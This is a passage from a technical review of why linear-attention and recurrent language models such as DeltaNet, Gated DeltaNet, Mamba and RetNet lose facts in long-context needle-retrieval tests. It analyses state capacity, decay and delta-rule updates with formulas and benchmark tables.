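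The first version of the paper supports this. In it, Haller and colleagues tested the 360-million-parameter students on LongBench, a set of tasks about long documents, and varied how much of each document the model received. DeltaNet's average score fell from 23.2 with 512 tokens to 15.2 with 8,000, whereas GLA's fell only from 25.3 to 23.7. Longer input apparently hurt DeltaNet's performance in general, not just its ability to find one number. GLA coped with the length, but this did not guarantee recall, since the larger GLA student recalled almost nothing from 1,000 tokens back in the later needle tests.

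The scores of Gated DeltaNet and xLSTM decline more smoothly, but also more steeply than the text after the needle would explain. By the same reasoning, Gated DeltaNet should have scored at least 41% at 4,000 tokens but scored 29.8%, and xLSTM should have scored at least 39% at 2,000 tokens but scored 25.2%.

### Instruction tuning raises recall with the same state

Haller and colleagues then fine-tuned the students on SmolTalk, a dataset of 1.1 million instructions and responses with about a billion tokens. In a separate experiment, they used the instruction-tuned version of SmolLM2 as the teacher. They used a billion tokens for the two alignment stages and ran the last stage on SmolTalk. The table compares the scores at 2,000 tokens and omits linear attention because it scored zero.

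| Student | S-NIAH-1, distilled only | S-NIAH-1, then tuned | S-NIAH-1, instruct teacher | S-NIAH-2, distilled only | S-NIAH-2, then tuned | S-NIAH-2, instruct teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 81.8 | 98.0 | 72.4 | 55.0 | 58.2 | 59.0 |
| xLSTM | 25.2 | 64.6 | 1.0 | 32.0 | 48.8 | 2.2 |
| DeltaNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 63.2 | 24.6 | 62.4 | 50.6 |
| KDA | 2.0 | 2.6 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 11.4 | 0.0 |
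| GLA | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 0.0 |
| RetNet | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Fine-tuning helped the stronger students a lot. At 4,000 tokens, it raised Gated DeltaNet's score on S-NIAH-1 from 29.8% to 65.8%. Haller and colleagues stress that tuning widened the gaps between architectures and left the basic constraints in place. That describes the ranking fairly, but the gains also count against their explanation of the failures. Tuning did not enlarge the state, so a lack of room can't have caused all the errors that tuning removed.

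The gains may come as much from longer sequences as from the instructions. The fine-tuning used SmolLM2's own recipe, which has a sequence length of 8,192 tokens according to *SmolLM2*, and SmolTalk contains a few thousand samples of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens. If the sequence length was unchanged, the students were probably first trained on long sequences at this stage.

The instruct-teacher results show that the ranking depends heavily on the training recipe. At 512 tokens, xLSTM scored 95.8% after ordinary distillation, close to Gated DeltaNet, but only 19.8% with the instruct teacher. DeltaNet, which had earlier fallen to zero, scored 63.2% at 2,000 tokens and 22.2% at 4,000. If those scores are right, a fixed limit of DeltaNet's state or update rule did not cause its earlier zero.

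The row may be unreliable, though. The paper's summary gives this model an average needle score of 40.1, but its 12 individual scores average 44.2, so at least one number is wrong. The model's results on seven standard benchmarks are also suspiciously close to Gated DeltaNet's, all within half a point. If the two runs accidentally shared a configuration, the row is not evidence about plain DeltaNet.

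### Most of the table may lie beyond the training length

Haller and colleagues report a sequence length of 512 tokens for their first experiment. They don't restate the length for the 10-billion-token run that produced the needle scores, but it was probably also 512. That is short for this kind of work. The distillation experiments in *On Subquadratic Architectures* (2026), which also compare xLSTM with Gated DeltaNet, use 4,096 tokens throughout.

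If the training length was 512, only the first column of scores falls within it, and the other three are at two, four and eight times that length. In the first column, Gated DeltaNet, DeltaNet and xLSTM are within four points of one another on S-NIAH-1 and within one point on S-NIAH-2. Gated DeltaNet's large lead appears only on longer texts, where it could come from better memory or better tolerance of unfamiliar lengths. The two don't always go together, since the Gated DeltaNet in *Kernelized Linear Attention* led the tests beyond its training length but recalled almost no UUIDs within it.

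Researchers have proposed five explanations for collapses like these:

- The state is full, because the text has written more associations into it than it can keep apart, and interference drowns the needle.
- The update rule loses the fact, because later tokens fade or overwrite the needle even though the state has room for it.
- The model has run past its training length, and its layers no longer work properly on texts longer than any it has seen.
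- Training does not teach the model to use its room, because predicting the next word of ordinary text seldom requires a detail from far back.
- The gates decide too early what to keep, because the model has to set them as it reads the needle, before it has seen the question.

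## First explanation: the state is full

The simplest explanation for a lost needle is that the state has run out of room. Haller and colleagues suggested roughly this when they described the states of their student models as "saturated". No update rule can store an unlimited number of independent facts in a fixed number of bits, but it is much less clear that models reach this limit in texts of a few thousand tokens, where many of them start to lose needles.

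### The counting argument

A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values. Suppose a text gives n facts, each with one of V equally likely values, chosen independently. For any given set of keys, there are Vⁿ possible texts. Once the model has finished reading, its answers depend only on the state and the question. If two texts leave the same state behind, the model gives the same answers to both, and at least one of those answers is wrong. A model that is always right therefore needs a different state for every text, so 2ᵇ must be at least Vⁿ, or

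b ≥ n log₂ V

A head with 128 × 128 numbers at 16 bits each has 262,144 bits. If each fact's value is one of 32,000 tokens, a fact takes about 15 bits, so the head can hold at most about 17,500 facts.

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this for copying. The model reads L random tokens from an alphabet of D and must repeat them all. Each state leads to one output, so the model can copy at most as many strings as it has possible states. If the state is more than one bit short of L log₂ D, the model gets over half of the strings wrong. The proof allows any number of parameters and any amount of computation per token, so it covers every update rule in this field. But it assumes uniformly random strings, and a copy counts as wrong if any token is wrong. Ordinary text is compressible, so a model could copy longer passages of it than the bound allows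 for random tokens.

Other proofs lead to the same conclusion for recall. Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2024), in *Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff*, showed that a recurrent model can solve MQAR only if its state grows at least in proportion to the length of the sequence. They assume that the numbers in the state are bounded and that the model solves the task exactly. Wen, Dang and Lyu (2024), in *RNNs Are Not Transformers (Yet)*, showed that letting the model write out intermediate steps before it answers doesn't help with associative recall if the state has too few bits for the text, since the extra steps can't restore what the state has lost. They also showed that adding a single Transformer layer does help.

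A useful model may still make some mistakes. Zhou (2026), in *The Impossibility Triangle of Long-Context Modeling*, covers this case with a bound on the number of facts that a model can recall if it gets each one right with probability 1 − ε:

n ≤ b / ((1 − ε) log₂ V − 1)

For the head above, accepting 10% errors raises the limit only from about 17,500 facts to 21,000. Zhou presents the result as a conflict between three properties: constant computation per token, constant memory, and recall that grows with the text. But the proof uses only the last two, so more computation per token would not get around the bound unless the model could reread the text.

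### The practical limit

The counting bound assumes perfect encoding, which linear attention doesn't achieve. Schlag and colleagues observed that a head with d_k key dimensions can hold at most d_k mutually orthogonal keys, which gives a much lower limit. With 128 dimensions, interference is unavoidable beyond 128 facts.

Some interference is harmless, though, because the model only has to give the right token a higher score than any other token. The practical limit depends on how much noise there can be before a wrong token scores higher. For plain linear attention, we can calculate this limit by assuming that the keys and values are random unit vectors with d_k and d_v dimensions, respectively, and that the model picks the candidate value whose dot product with the output is largest.

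1. The right value scores about 1, because the output contains one full copy of it.
2. Every other stored fact i adds (kᵢᵀkⱼ)(vᵢᵀu) to the score of a candidate u when the model reads with key kⱼ. Two random unit vectors in d dimensions have a dot product of typical size 1/√d, so each of these terms has a typical size of 1/√(d_k d_v).
3. The terms have random signs and partly cancel. With n facts, their sum has a typical size of σ = √(n / (d_k d_v)).
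4. The right value has to beat V rivals, and the largest of V random scores is about σ√(2 ln V).

The right value wins about half the time when that largest rival also scores 1, which happens at

n ≈ d_k d_v / (2 ln V)

For a head of 128 × 128 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000, this gives 16,384 / 20.7, or roughly 790 facts. That is six times the number of orthogonal keys but less than a twentieth of the counting bound. The limit is equivalent to about 0.72 bits of information per number in the state, for any vocabulary size. Storing each number at 32 bits instead of 16 would double the counting bound but not change this limit, because the noise comes from overlapping keys and values rather than from rounding.

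The limit grows in proportion to the size of the matrix, so doubling both dimensions quadruples it. Vocabulary size matters much less. With 1,000 possible values instead of 32,000, the same head could hold about 1,190 facts.

### Hashing in trained Mamba models

The calculation assumes random keys and a particular way of reading the state, and a trained model could do something else. Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba*, checked this by working out how Mamba, the predecessor of Mamba-2, solves associative recall. They removed the gates, the decay and the nonlinear parts from a one-layer model, which left plain linear attention with a short convolution in front. They then trained it on the task and compared its weights with a proposed circuit:

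1. The model represents each token as a vector with far fewer dimensions than there are tokens in the vocabulary.
2. The convolution pairs each token with the one before it, so that the layer has the key at hand when it reads the value.
3. The layer compresses the key further and adds the key-value product to the state.
4. When the key appears again as a question, the layer compresses it in the same way and reads the state. The model then compares the result with the vectors of all tokens and outputs the best match.

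Koren and colleagues describe the compression as a hash function. A hash table stores each item under a short code computed from the item's name. Here the code is a vector, and two keys with similar codes partly collide, which is the interference in the earlier calculation. The codes can be short because, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, a linear map can keep V vectors nearly orthogonal in a number of dimensions that grows only with log V.

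The trained weights matched the circuit closely. Projecting the state back onto the vocabulary revealed the table of facts from the prompt. Without the convolution, recall failed completely. The model had also learned to put keys and values in separate, orthogonal sets of directions, which the proposed circuit did not require. In a list of facts, each value is followed by the next key, and a layer that stored these accidental pairs as facts would double the number of items in its state. With separate directions, the accidental pairs add almost no noise.

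From this circuit, Koren and colleagues derived a formula for the probability of correct recall. With the symbols used above, it is

p ≈ Φ( √(d_k d_v / (a·n + d_k)) − √(2 ln V) )

Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below x. The constant a is 1 for a single question and about 5/4 for MQAR, where the random padding between questions sometimes looks like another fact. The extra d_k in the denominator accounts for the overlap between the right value and its rivals, which exists even when the state holds only one fact. When n is large compared with d_k, the formula gives 50% at the limit derived above.

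The state therefore has to grow in proportion to the number of facts times log V. The paper also proves that any model with a fixed-size state needs at least this much, up to a constant factor. So a better update rule could reduce the constant, but the state would still have to grow in the same proportion.

For the 128 × 128 head, the overlap term lowers the halfway point from 790 facts to about 660. But √(2 ln V) somewhat overstates the best score among 32,000 rivals, and correcting that alone would raise the halfway point to about 1,010. The two corrections largely cancel, so 790 is a reasonable round figure. The table shows how recall changes around that point without either correction.

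| Facts in the head | Expected recall |
|---|---|
| 200 | almost 100% |
| 400 | 97% |
| 800 | 49% |
| 1,600 | 9% |
| 3,200 | 1% |

In tests with many combinations of dimensions, the accuracy of the trained linear models was close to the predicted curve. The full Mamba, with its gates and nonlinear parts, followed a curve of the same shape but did better, as if each fact made half as much noise. The researchers fitted that factor to the results rather than deriving it. For models with several layers, recall depended on the number of layers multiplied by the state dimension. One layer with a state dimension of 12, two with 6, three with 4 and four with 3 all scored about 38%.

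A larger experiment used vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens and sequences of up to 4,000 tokens, with one fact for every four tokens. As the vocabulary grew, accuracy fell somewhat faster than the formula implies. Koren and colleagues reported the best result from several training runs at each setting, so a typical run could do worse. They chose the best result because they wanted to measure how much a state can hold, rather than how often training produces a model that uses that capacity.

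They found a similar trend in ordinary language models but did not fit it numerically. They gave pretrained Mamba-2 models (370 million to 2.7 billion parameters) a list of random eight-letter keys with five-digit values, then repeated one of the keys. Accuracy declined as the list grew. The largest model did best, but the smaller ones did not rank consistently by size.

### Experiments that vary the size of the state

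If capacity limits recall, a larger state should help. Arora and colleagues tested this on MQAR with six types of model, varying settings such as width that change the size of the state. Within each type, a larger state almost always gave better recall, but recall differed greatly between types with states of equal size. Among the existing designs, Mamba had the best recall for its state size, and two older designs that rely on long convolutions, H3 and Hyena, did much worse. The models were trained on sequences of 256 tokens with up to 64 pairs but tested on sequences of 1,024 tokens with up to 256 pairs, so some of the errors may come from the unfamiliar length.

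*Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026), a study of how memory limits reasoning, includes a cleaner sweep that varied only the state dimension and the number of facts. The model was a gated linear-attention network with four blocks and a width of 128, and the task was associative recall with a vocabulary of 64. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent over five training runs.

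| State dimension | 8 facts | 16 facts | 24 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84 | 23 | 10 |
| 8 | 93 | 42 | 20 |
| 16 | 98 | 67 | 38 |
| 32 | 100 | 89 | 80 |
| 64 | 100 | 98 | 91 |
| 128 | 100 | 99 | 96 |

Accuracy rises with the state dimension in every column, and more facts need a larger state. The median run needed a dimension of 8 to reach 90% accuracy with 8 facts, 32 with 16 facts and 64 with 24 facts. A softmax model scored at least 99.9% throughout.

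This is good evidence that state size matters, but by the noise formula the states were far from full. If a block with a state dimension of 64 holds 64 × 128 numbers, the formula allows several hundred facts at 90% accuracy, yet the models needed a state that large for only 24 facts. The required size also grew eightfold when the number of facts tripled, whereas the law of Koren and colleagues predicts roughly threefold growth. Differences between training runs suggest that a larger state, besides adding capacity, makes a workable solution easier to find. With 16 facts and a state dimension of 16, one run scored 35% and two others scored 92%, although their states were the same size.

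The evidence is stronger for plain linear attention, which reached 98% with 8 facts at the largest state dimension. With 16 facts it never did better than 11% at any dimension Zhang tried, so its failure can't be due to a shortage of numbers in the state.

Zhou compared small two-layer models with the counting bound and found that they all used less than 0.1% of it. The test could hardly have produced a higher figure, because the bound for these models was about 18,700 facts and a 32-token sequence had room for at most 10. The alphabet also had only 32 tokens to serve as keys. Gated linear attention recalled 9 of the 10 facts.

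When the sequence length doubled to 64 tokens, gated linear attention could recall only 4 facts. Zhou trained a separate model for every combination of length and number of facts, so the models tested on longer sequences had also trained on them. The counting bound doesn't depend on length, so the extra filler must have either added noise to the state or made the task harder to learn. Increasing Mamba's state dimension from 16 to 64 made no difference on the shorter sequences, where both versions recalled one fact.

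### Larger states in language models

Enlarging a language model's state usually means adding parameters, so it is hard to tell which change caused an improvement. Arora and colleagues avoided this with a model called Based, which combines linear attention with softmax attention over the last 64 tokens. Before a key enters the state, the linear layers expand it by adding the products of its entries, so a key with 16 numbers becomes one with 153. The expansion has no learned parameters, and it brings the dot product of two keys closer to the exponential in softmax attention, so well-matched keys stand out more.

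They trained versions with about 362 million parameters on 10 billion tokens and varied the size of the expanded keys. The table shows perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on tokens that the model could recall from earlier in the text. The other two columns give scores for extracting details from documents (FDA) and answering questions about a passage (SQuAD).

| Key size after expansion | Perplexity on recall tokens | FDA | SQuAD |
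|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.18 | 12.8 | 22.4 |
| 153 | 2.07 | 11.7 | 25.1 |
| 325 | 2.02 | 20.9 | 24.8 |
| 561 | 2.00 | 12.9 | 26.7 |

Perplexity improves steadily as the state grows about twelvefold, with smaller gains at the end. The FDA scores rise and fall, and the largest state scores no higher than the smallest. A Transformer of similar size had a perplexity of 1.87 on the recall tokens and scored 58.0 on FDA, so a much larger state closed only part of the gap.

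Changes that kept the linear-attention state the same size had larger effects on FDA. With expanded keys of 153 numbers, removing the decay lowered the score from 11.7 to 1.7, and removing the short convolutions instead lowered it to 2.4. For this task, what the model wrote into its state and how it read it back mattered more than the state's size.

Jelassi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from pretrained models. They compared Mamba with Pythia, a family of Transformers trained on the same data, at sizes from about 400 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The smallest Pythia copied passages of web text far better than the largest Mamba, although Mamba's state had enough bits to store them. The smallest Pythia also beat the largest Mamba in a phonebook test once the list had 70 or more entries. Seventy random ten-digit numbers carry about 2,300 bits, which would fit into 146 sixteen-bit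 numbers. Even with the names added, a shortage of storage does not plausibly explain failure at this length.

One result from Jelassi and colleagues does favor the capacity view. When they shuffled the words of the passages, copying got worse in both types of model, but more so in Mamba, and the largest Mamba model never copied a 300-token string correctly. They attribute this to shuffled text being harder to compress. That is a reasonable interpretation, but shuffled text is also unlike the training data, and recurrent models may handle unfamiliar text less well.

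### Can one needle overflow a state?

These limits concern how many facts a state can hold, but they can still explain failures on single-needle tests because the haystack tokens also write to the state. The n in the noise formula is therefore closer to the number of tokens in the text than to the number of planted facts.

Taken at face value, though, the formula implies that a haystack of 4,096 tokens would not fill the state. Lindqvist and Orvieto's models have 131,072 numbers in each layer's state. With a vocabulary of 32,000, one layer could hold about 6,300 associations before recall fell to half, which is more than the haystack would add even if every token wrote at full strength. A Mamba-2 layer of width 2,048 could hold about 25,000 associations. Yet the Mamba-2 model that Huang tested, which has wider layers, retrieved none of the numbers hidden in 4,096 tokens of essays.

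A model can also reduce noise by writing haystack tokens to the state more weakly. If they are written at a tenth of the needle's strength, each adds a hundredth as much to the variance of the noise, so 4,096 of them add as much as about 41 tokens at full strength. Koren's models learned separate directions for keys and values, and a language model that learned separate directions for needles and essays would get a similar effect.

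Defenders of the capacity view can argue that real keys are far from random. If the keys in a text use only 16 of a head's 128 dimensions, the noise is as large as in a head with 16 key dimensions, and the limit falls from 790 facts to about 100. This could well happen in natural language, where many tokens play similar roles. But then recall fails while most of the state is empty, because training has not spread the keys out.

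Repeated filler is even worse for plain linear attention. Noise from different tokens partly cancels, but noise from identical tokens always has the same sign and adds up in full. Without decay, the roughly 170 repetitions of the filler in a 4,096-token S-NIAH-1 prompt produce as much noise as 24 × 170², or nearly 700,000, different tokens. The noise from five short sentences, repeated, can therefore hide a needle even when the state has not reached its capacity in bits.

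### Gradual noise and sudden collapse

A second objection is that noise grows gradually, while needle scores sometimes collapse. In the table for the 128 × 128 head, recall falls from 97% at 400 facts to 1% at 3,200. If every token adds to the noise, the text would have to become eight times as long to produce the same drop.

This objection is weaker than it looks, because that table covers only one-token answers, and exact match magnifies errors in longer ones. Suppose a model returns a seven-token number correctly 96% of the time, so that each token is right about 99.4% of the time if the errors are independent. Doubling the number of associations in the state then lowers the score to about 6% if the model has to choose each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, or to between 40% and 50% if it only has to choose among the ten digits. Either drop would look sudden on a chart with one point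 per doubling.

Some collapses in the tests by Haller and colleagues are no steeper than this. The xLSTM student's score on S-NIAH-1 fell from 78.0% to 25.2% when the text doubled from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens. Noise could also explain why the total length mattered, and not only the length of the text after the needle. In a state without decay, tokens before the needle interfere with it as much as tokens after it.

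A full state does not easily explain DeltaNet's fall from 96.2% to zero over the same range. The delta rule writes so little for repeated filler that the state should have been hardly any fuller at 2,000 tokens than at 1,000. A more direct test of the capacity view would keep the text length fixed and increase the information in the needle, since a full state should lose the larger needles first.

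## Second explanation: the update rule loses the fact

A state can also lose a fact it still has room for, because every later token changes the state and may weaken or overwrite the fact. On this view, recall depends less on the state's size than on how the update rule edits it. *Gated DeltaNet-2* describes the difficulty as "how to edit this compressed memory without scrambling existing associations".

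Models with larger states do not always recall more. *Gated Slot Attention for Efficient Linear-Time Sequence Modeling* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compared five recurrent models with 1.3 billion parameters on six tasks that require recalling details from a document of up to 2,000 tokens. The paper's model, Gated Slot Attention (GSA), keeps 64 slots in each head, each with its own gate, and reads them with a softmax. HGRN2 is related to GLA, but lowering its gate automatically strengthens the write.

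| Model | How old content fades | Numbers in the state (whole model) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetNet | Constant decay | 25.2 million | 28.4 |
| GLA | Gates | 12.6 million | 31.4 |
| GSA | Gates | 6.3 million | 31.8 |
| HGRN2 | Gates | 6.3 million | 25.9 |
| Mamba | Gates | 3.1 million | 27.7 |

RetNet's state is eight times as large as Mamba's, but its score is less than one point higher, and GLA beats RetNet with a state half the size. However, these comparisons don't isolate the effect of editing. GSA and HGRN2 both have gates, and their states are the same size, but GSA scores six points higher. Part of that advantage may come from GSA's softmax, which changes how the model reads the state rather than how it edits it.

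A smaller experiment in the same paper isolates the gate. With 340 million parameters, GSA had a perplexity of 13.51. Replacing the gate with a decay that ignores the text raised this to 15.83, and removing decay raised it to 16.94. The number of slots mattered far less, with a perplexity of 13.74 for 32 slots and 13.46 for 128. But perplexity mostly reflects how well a model predicts ordinary words, so these figures are only indirect evidence about rare facts.

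### RetNet's constant decay

RetNet is the easiest model to analyze because its decay is the same for every text. By default, Sun and colleagues give head h, counting from zero, the decay γ = 1 − 2^(−5−h). After n tokens, a fact has γⁿ of its original strength. Their 1.3-billion-parameter model has eight heads, and the table shows how much of a fact four of them would keep.

| Head | γ | Left after 512 tokens | Left after 2,048 tokens |
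|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − 1/32 | 0.00001% | Practically nothing |
| 3 | 1 − 1/256 | 13% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 1 − 1/1,024 | 61% | 14% |
| 7 | 1 − 1/4,096 | 88% | 61% |

At the faster rates that Sun and colleagues used in their language-modelling runs, the slowest head keeps 37% after 512 tokens and 2% after 2,048.

The RetNet student that Haller and colleagues distilled scored zero on S-NIAH-1 at 1,000 tokens, and fading alone can't explain this. About half of the needles in such a text lie within the last 500 tokens, so with either set of rates the slowest head would still have held them at 37% strength or more. A weak signal is also harmless in itself, because RetNet normalizes each head's output separately, and Sun and colleagues point out that multiplying that output by a constant doesn't change the result. In an otherwise empty head, a needle at 37% strength would be as readable as a fresh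 one, but a slow head also keeps the rest of the text.

With essays as the haystack, the same student returned 10.2% of the numbers at 1,000 tokens. A constant decay fades the needle equally in both haystacks, so the difference must come from what the haystack leaves in the state. In head 7, a needle halfway through the text keeps 88% of its strength. But the filler repeats about 42 times in 1,000 tokens, and without a delta rule each of its associations builds up to about 37 times the strength of a single write. Head 0 decays fast enough to keep the filler below twice the strength of a single write, but that decay also erases the needle.

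### How much decay is best

An idealized calculation illustrates what a head gains and loses by fading. It assumes that keys are random d-dimensional vectors, that keys and values have length one, and that every token is written at full strength, so it does not describe a trained model. The text has T tokens, and the needle lies D tokens back.

Without decay, a read with the needle's key returns the needle at strength 1, and each of the other tokens adds an error with an average squared size of 1/d. The squared signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about d/T. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, derive the same ratio. A constant decay γ changes both signal and noise:

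1. The needle's strength falls to γ^D.
2. A token a steps back fades too, so the squared size of its error is only γ^(2a)/d. Over a long text these errors add up to 1/(d(1 − γ²)).
3. The squared signal-to-noise ratio becomes d·γ^(2D)·(1 − γ²). The factor γ^(2D) favors slow fading, and the factor 1 − γ² favors fast fading.
4. The product is largest when γ² = D/(D + 1). Unless D is very small, the ratio is then close to d/(eD), where e is about 2.718.

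*Theory of the superposition principle for randomized connectionist representations in neural networks* (2017) contains the same signal and noise terms for a recurrent network with decay.

The best constant decay beats no decay if eD is less than T, that is, if the needle lies in roughly the last 37% of the text. The sum in step 2 slightly overstates the noise in a finite text. With the exact sum, a weak enough decay helps any needle in the last half, but the gain in the squared ratio is only about 11% for a needle 37% of the way back from the end, and it falls to zero at the midpoint. For needles in the first half, any constant decay makes recall worse.

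In the capacity calculation for a head of 128 × 128 numbers, recall fell to half at about 790 associations in total. With the best constant decay, the same head recalls a needle half the time at a distance of about 290 tokens, however long the text is. Decay replaces the limit on text length with a tighter limit on the distance to the needle.

The best decay rate γ for a needle D tokens back is roughly 1 − 1/(2D), so each decay rate suits one distance. RetNet's head 0 is best for needles 16 tokens back, and head 7 is best for needles 2,048 tokens back. *A theory of sequence indexing and working memory in recurrent neural networks* (2018) likewise found that a network of a given size has the most capacity at one decay time.

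Sun and colleagues tested whether using several decay rates helps in models with 200 million parameters. The standard RetNet had a perplexity of 26.05. Giving every head the same decay rate raised it to 27.02, and removing the decay raised it to 27.86. Narrowing the heads, which cut the state to a quarter of its size, raised it to 27.68, almost as much as removing the decay did.

With gates, a head no longer has to suit one distance. The needle's strength is the product of all the gates that follow it, so it can stay near one at any distance, but only if the gates are extremely close to one. Gates of 0.999 leave less than 2% of a fact's strength after 4,096 tokens, while gates of 0.9999 leave 66%. *DRetHTR* (2026) describes gated retention, a successor to RetNet's mechanism. Gated retention raises its gates by taking the 16th root of a number between 0 and 1. Even so, a value of 0.5 gives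 a gate of 0.958, which halves a fact's strength every 16 tokens.

Training doesn't necessarily favor such high gates. *Elucidating the Design Space of Decay in Linear Attention* (Qin, Shen and Zhong, 2025) compared ways of computing the decay in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. The effective decay values fell within a limited range, and values too close to 0 or 1 hurt performance.

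### The Gated DeltaNet case study

The idea that decay and overwriting fail on different kinds of text comes mainly from the Gated DeltaNet paper. In the first version (December 2024), Yang and colleagues argued that gates and the delta rule complement each other, since a gate can clear the state quickly and the delta rule can change one association at a time. In the March 2025 revision, they supported this with a case study on RULER's single-needle tasks.

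The study compares DeltaNet, which uses only the delta rule; Mamba-2, which uses only a decay gate; and Gated DeltaNet, which uses both. Each model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on 100 billion tokens of educational web text, in sequences of 4,000 tokens. Only the tests at 8,000 tokens go beyond the training length. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Task | Length | DeltaNet | Mamba-2 | Gated DeltaNet |
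|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-NIAH-1 (number in filler) | 1K | 97.4 | 99.2 | 98.4 |
| S-NIAH-1 | 2K | 96.8 | 98.8 | 88.4 |
| S-NIAH-1 | 4K | 99.0 | 65.4 | 91.4 |
| S-NIAH-1 | 8K | 98.8 | 30.4 | 91.8 |
| S-NIAH-2 (number in essays) | 4K | 18.6 | 56.2 | 92.2 |
| S-NIAH-3 (UUID in essays) | 1K | 85.2 | 64.4 | 86.6 |
| S-NIAH-3 | 2K | 47.0 | 47.6 | 84.2 |
| S-NIAH-3 | 4K | 22.4 | 4.6 | 27.6 |

DeltaNet is almost perfect with repeated filler at every length but recalls fewer than one number in five from 4,000 tokens of essays. Mamba-2 recalls those numbers much better than DeltaNet but does much worse with long repeated filler. On UUIDs in essays, Mamba-2 scores about the same as DeltaNet at 2,000 tokens and well below it at 1,000 and 4,000. Yang and colleagues conclude that decay hurts retention, that gates help a model filter out irrelevant text, and that the delta rule helps it memorize complex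 values such as UUIDs.

Mamba-2's scores with filler closely fit the first conclusion. If the model recalled every needle within about 2,600 tokens of the end and none further back, and needles were placed at random depths, it would score 100% at 2,000 tokens, 63% at 4,000 and 32% at 8,000. The actual scores are 98.8%, 65.4% and 30.4%. A breakdown of the scores by needle depth could test this interpretation. Huang's results for a different Mamba-2 are a reason for caution, because that model recalled needles at the very start of the text more often than needles in the middle.

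A fixed reach fits the results less well when the filler text is essays. Mamba-2 scored 17.0% on S-NIAH-2 at 8,000 tokens. That score implies a reach of about 1,400 tokens, compared with 2,300 in the 4,000-token test. Either the essays add noise that shortens the reach, or the model handles essays worse beyond its training length.

If the state were full, it should lose larger needles such as UUIDs first, but DeltaNet did no worse on UUIDs (22.4%) than on numbers (18.6%) at 4,000 tokens. It seems to have either kept a needle well enough to return all of it or lost it altogether. The other two models did far worse on UUIDs, which fits a gradual loss of precision.

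### Why repeated filler suits the delta rule

Because the delta rule writes only the difference between a new value and what the state already returns, repeated text soon stops changing the state:

1. On the first pass, the head stores the filler's associations. With a write strength β below one it closes only part of each gap, but every repetition multiplies the remaining gap by 1 − β. At β = 0.5, only a thousandth of the gap is left after ten passes.
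2. Once the state returns the right value for a filler key, the difference is zero and the update changes nothing. As Irie and Gershman explain, the purely additive rule would write the full value again.
3. The needle has a new key, so the head writes it at close to full strength if β is near one. This slightly disturbs the filler associations with overlapping keys.
4. The next few passes correct those errors. In doing so, they remove the part of the needle that lies along the filler's keys.
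5. The filler is then exact again, and further repetitions do the needle no harm.

If the filler has 24 random keys in a head with 128 key dimensions, step 4 removes about 19% of the needle. This loss doesn't grow with the length of the text, which is consistent with DeltaNet's steady scores of 97% to 99%.

The correction depends on closely matching keys. *Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) measures this in an idealized memory with 128-dimensional keys. The experiment stores an old value and then a new one under noisy copies of the same key, and compares how closely the result resembles each value. With exact keys, the delta rule favored the new value by a margin of 0.999. The margin fell to 0.738 at a noise level of 0.05 and to 0.128 at 0.20. The additive rule favored neither value at any noise level.

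In repeated filler, each word follows the same words every time, so its keys should match closely from one repetition to the next. An essay rarely repeats itself exactly, so the delta rule can cancel much less.

### Why essays cause collisions without a gate

When DeltaNet writes to memory, the correction also changes values stored under overlapping keys, as *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention* (2026) points out. *Kalman Delta Networks* (2026) describes these writes as selective, leaving other associations unchanged, but strictly this holds only for associations whose keys are orthogonal to the new key.

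In the same idealized calculation, if the keys are random, each new write removes on average a share β/d of any older association, where β is the write strength. After n new tokens, (1 − β/d)ⁿ of the needle's original strength remains. With d = 128 and β = 1, that is 37% after 128 tokens and 2% after 512. With β = 0.1, it is 67% after 512 tokens, but only 4% after 4,096.

DeltaNet therefore forgets even though its formula has no decay term. If every token uses the same β and a new random key, the best achievable squared signal-to-noise ratio for a distant needle is about d/(eD), the same as with constant decay. *Kathleen Remembers* (2026) reports an exact version of this equivalence in a recurrent memory based on Fourier transforms, where erasing one key amounts to slightly erasing everything.

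*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) similarly describes new writes overwriting old ones along shared key directions once the number of distinct associations exceeds the state's capacity. Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on the failure to clear old information, which stays superimposed in the state until the model can't tell the pieces apart. The two descriptions are compatible, because DeltaNet can choose between overwriting and keeping old information only by changing the write strength, β. Strong writes clear old essay text but soon erase the needle, while weak writes preserve the needle along with everything stored before it.

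In principle, DeltaNet could avoid this by writing strongly until the needle arrives and weakly afterward, but it would have to detect the needle and then treat the rest of the essay as unimportant. Even then, clearing the state would take time. Each write affects only one key direction, so a head with 128 key dimensions needs at least 128 full-strength writes to replace everything it holds.

### What the gate adds

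A gate near zero can clear a whole head in a single token. Combined with the delta rule, it offers a way to keep a needle in an essay:

1. Before the needle, gates below one fade the earlier essay text, so the head holds little noise when the needle arrives.
2. The delta rule removes whatever the state still returns under the needle's key and writes the new value in its place.
3. After the needle, gates close to one and weak writes let the model keep the needle while it reads on.

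The case study does not show that Gated DeltaNet works exactly like this, since Yang and colleagues report its answers but not its gate values. But the model scored 92.2% on S-NIAH-2 at 4,000 tokens, so it must have recalled many needles from far back in the text. A constant decay with random keys could not do this, which suggests that it had learned to treat tokens differently.

The delta rule also limits the damage when gates are too low. With an additive update, repeated filler builds up while the needle fades. In a Gated DeltaNet head, each filler association stays at about the strength of a single write, because the delta rule replaces only what decay has removed. By the earlier noise calculation, a needle in the 128 × 128 head with the 24 filler keys could fade to about a quarter of its strength before a wrong value scored higher. This may be why Gated DeltaNet still scored 91.8% with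 filler at 8,000 tokens, compared with 30.4% for Mamba-2.

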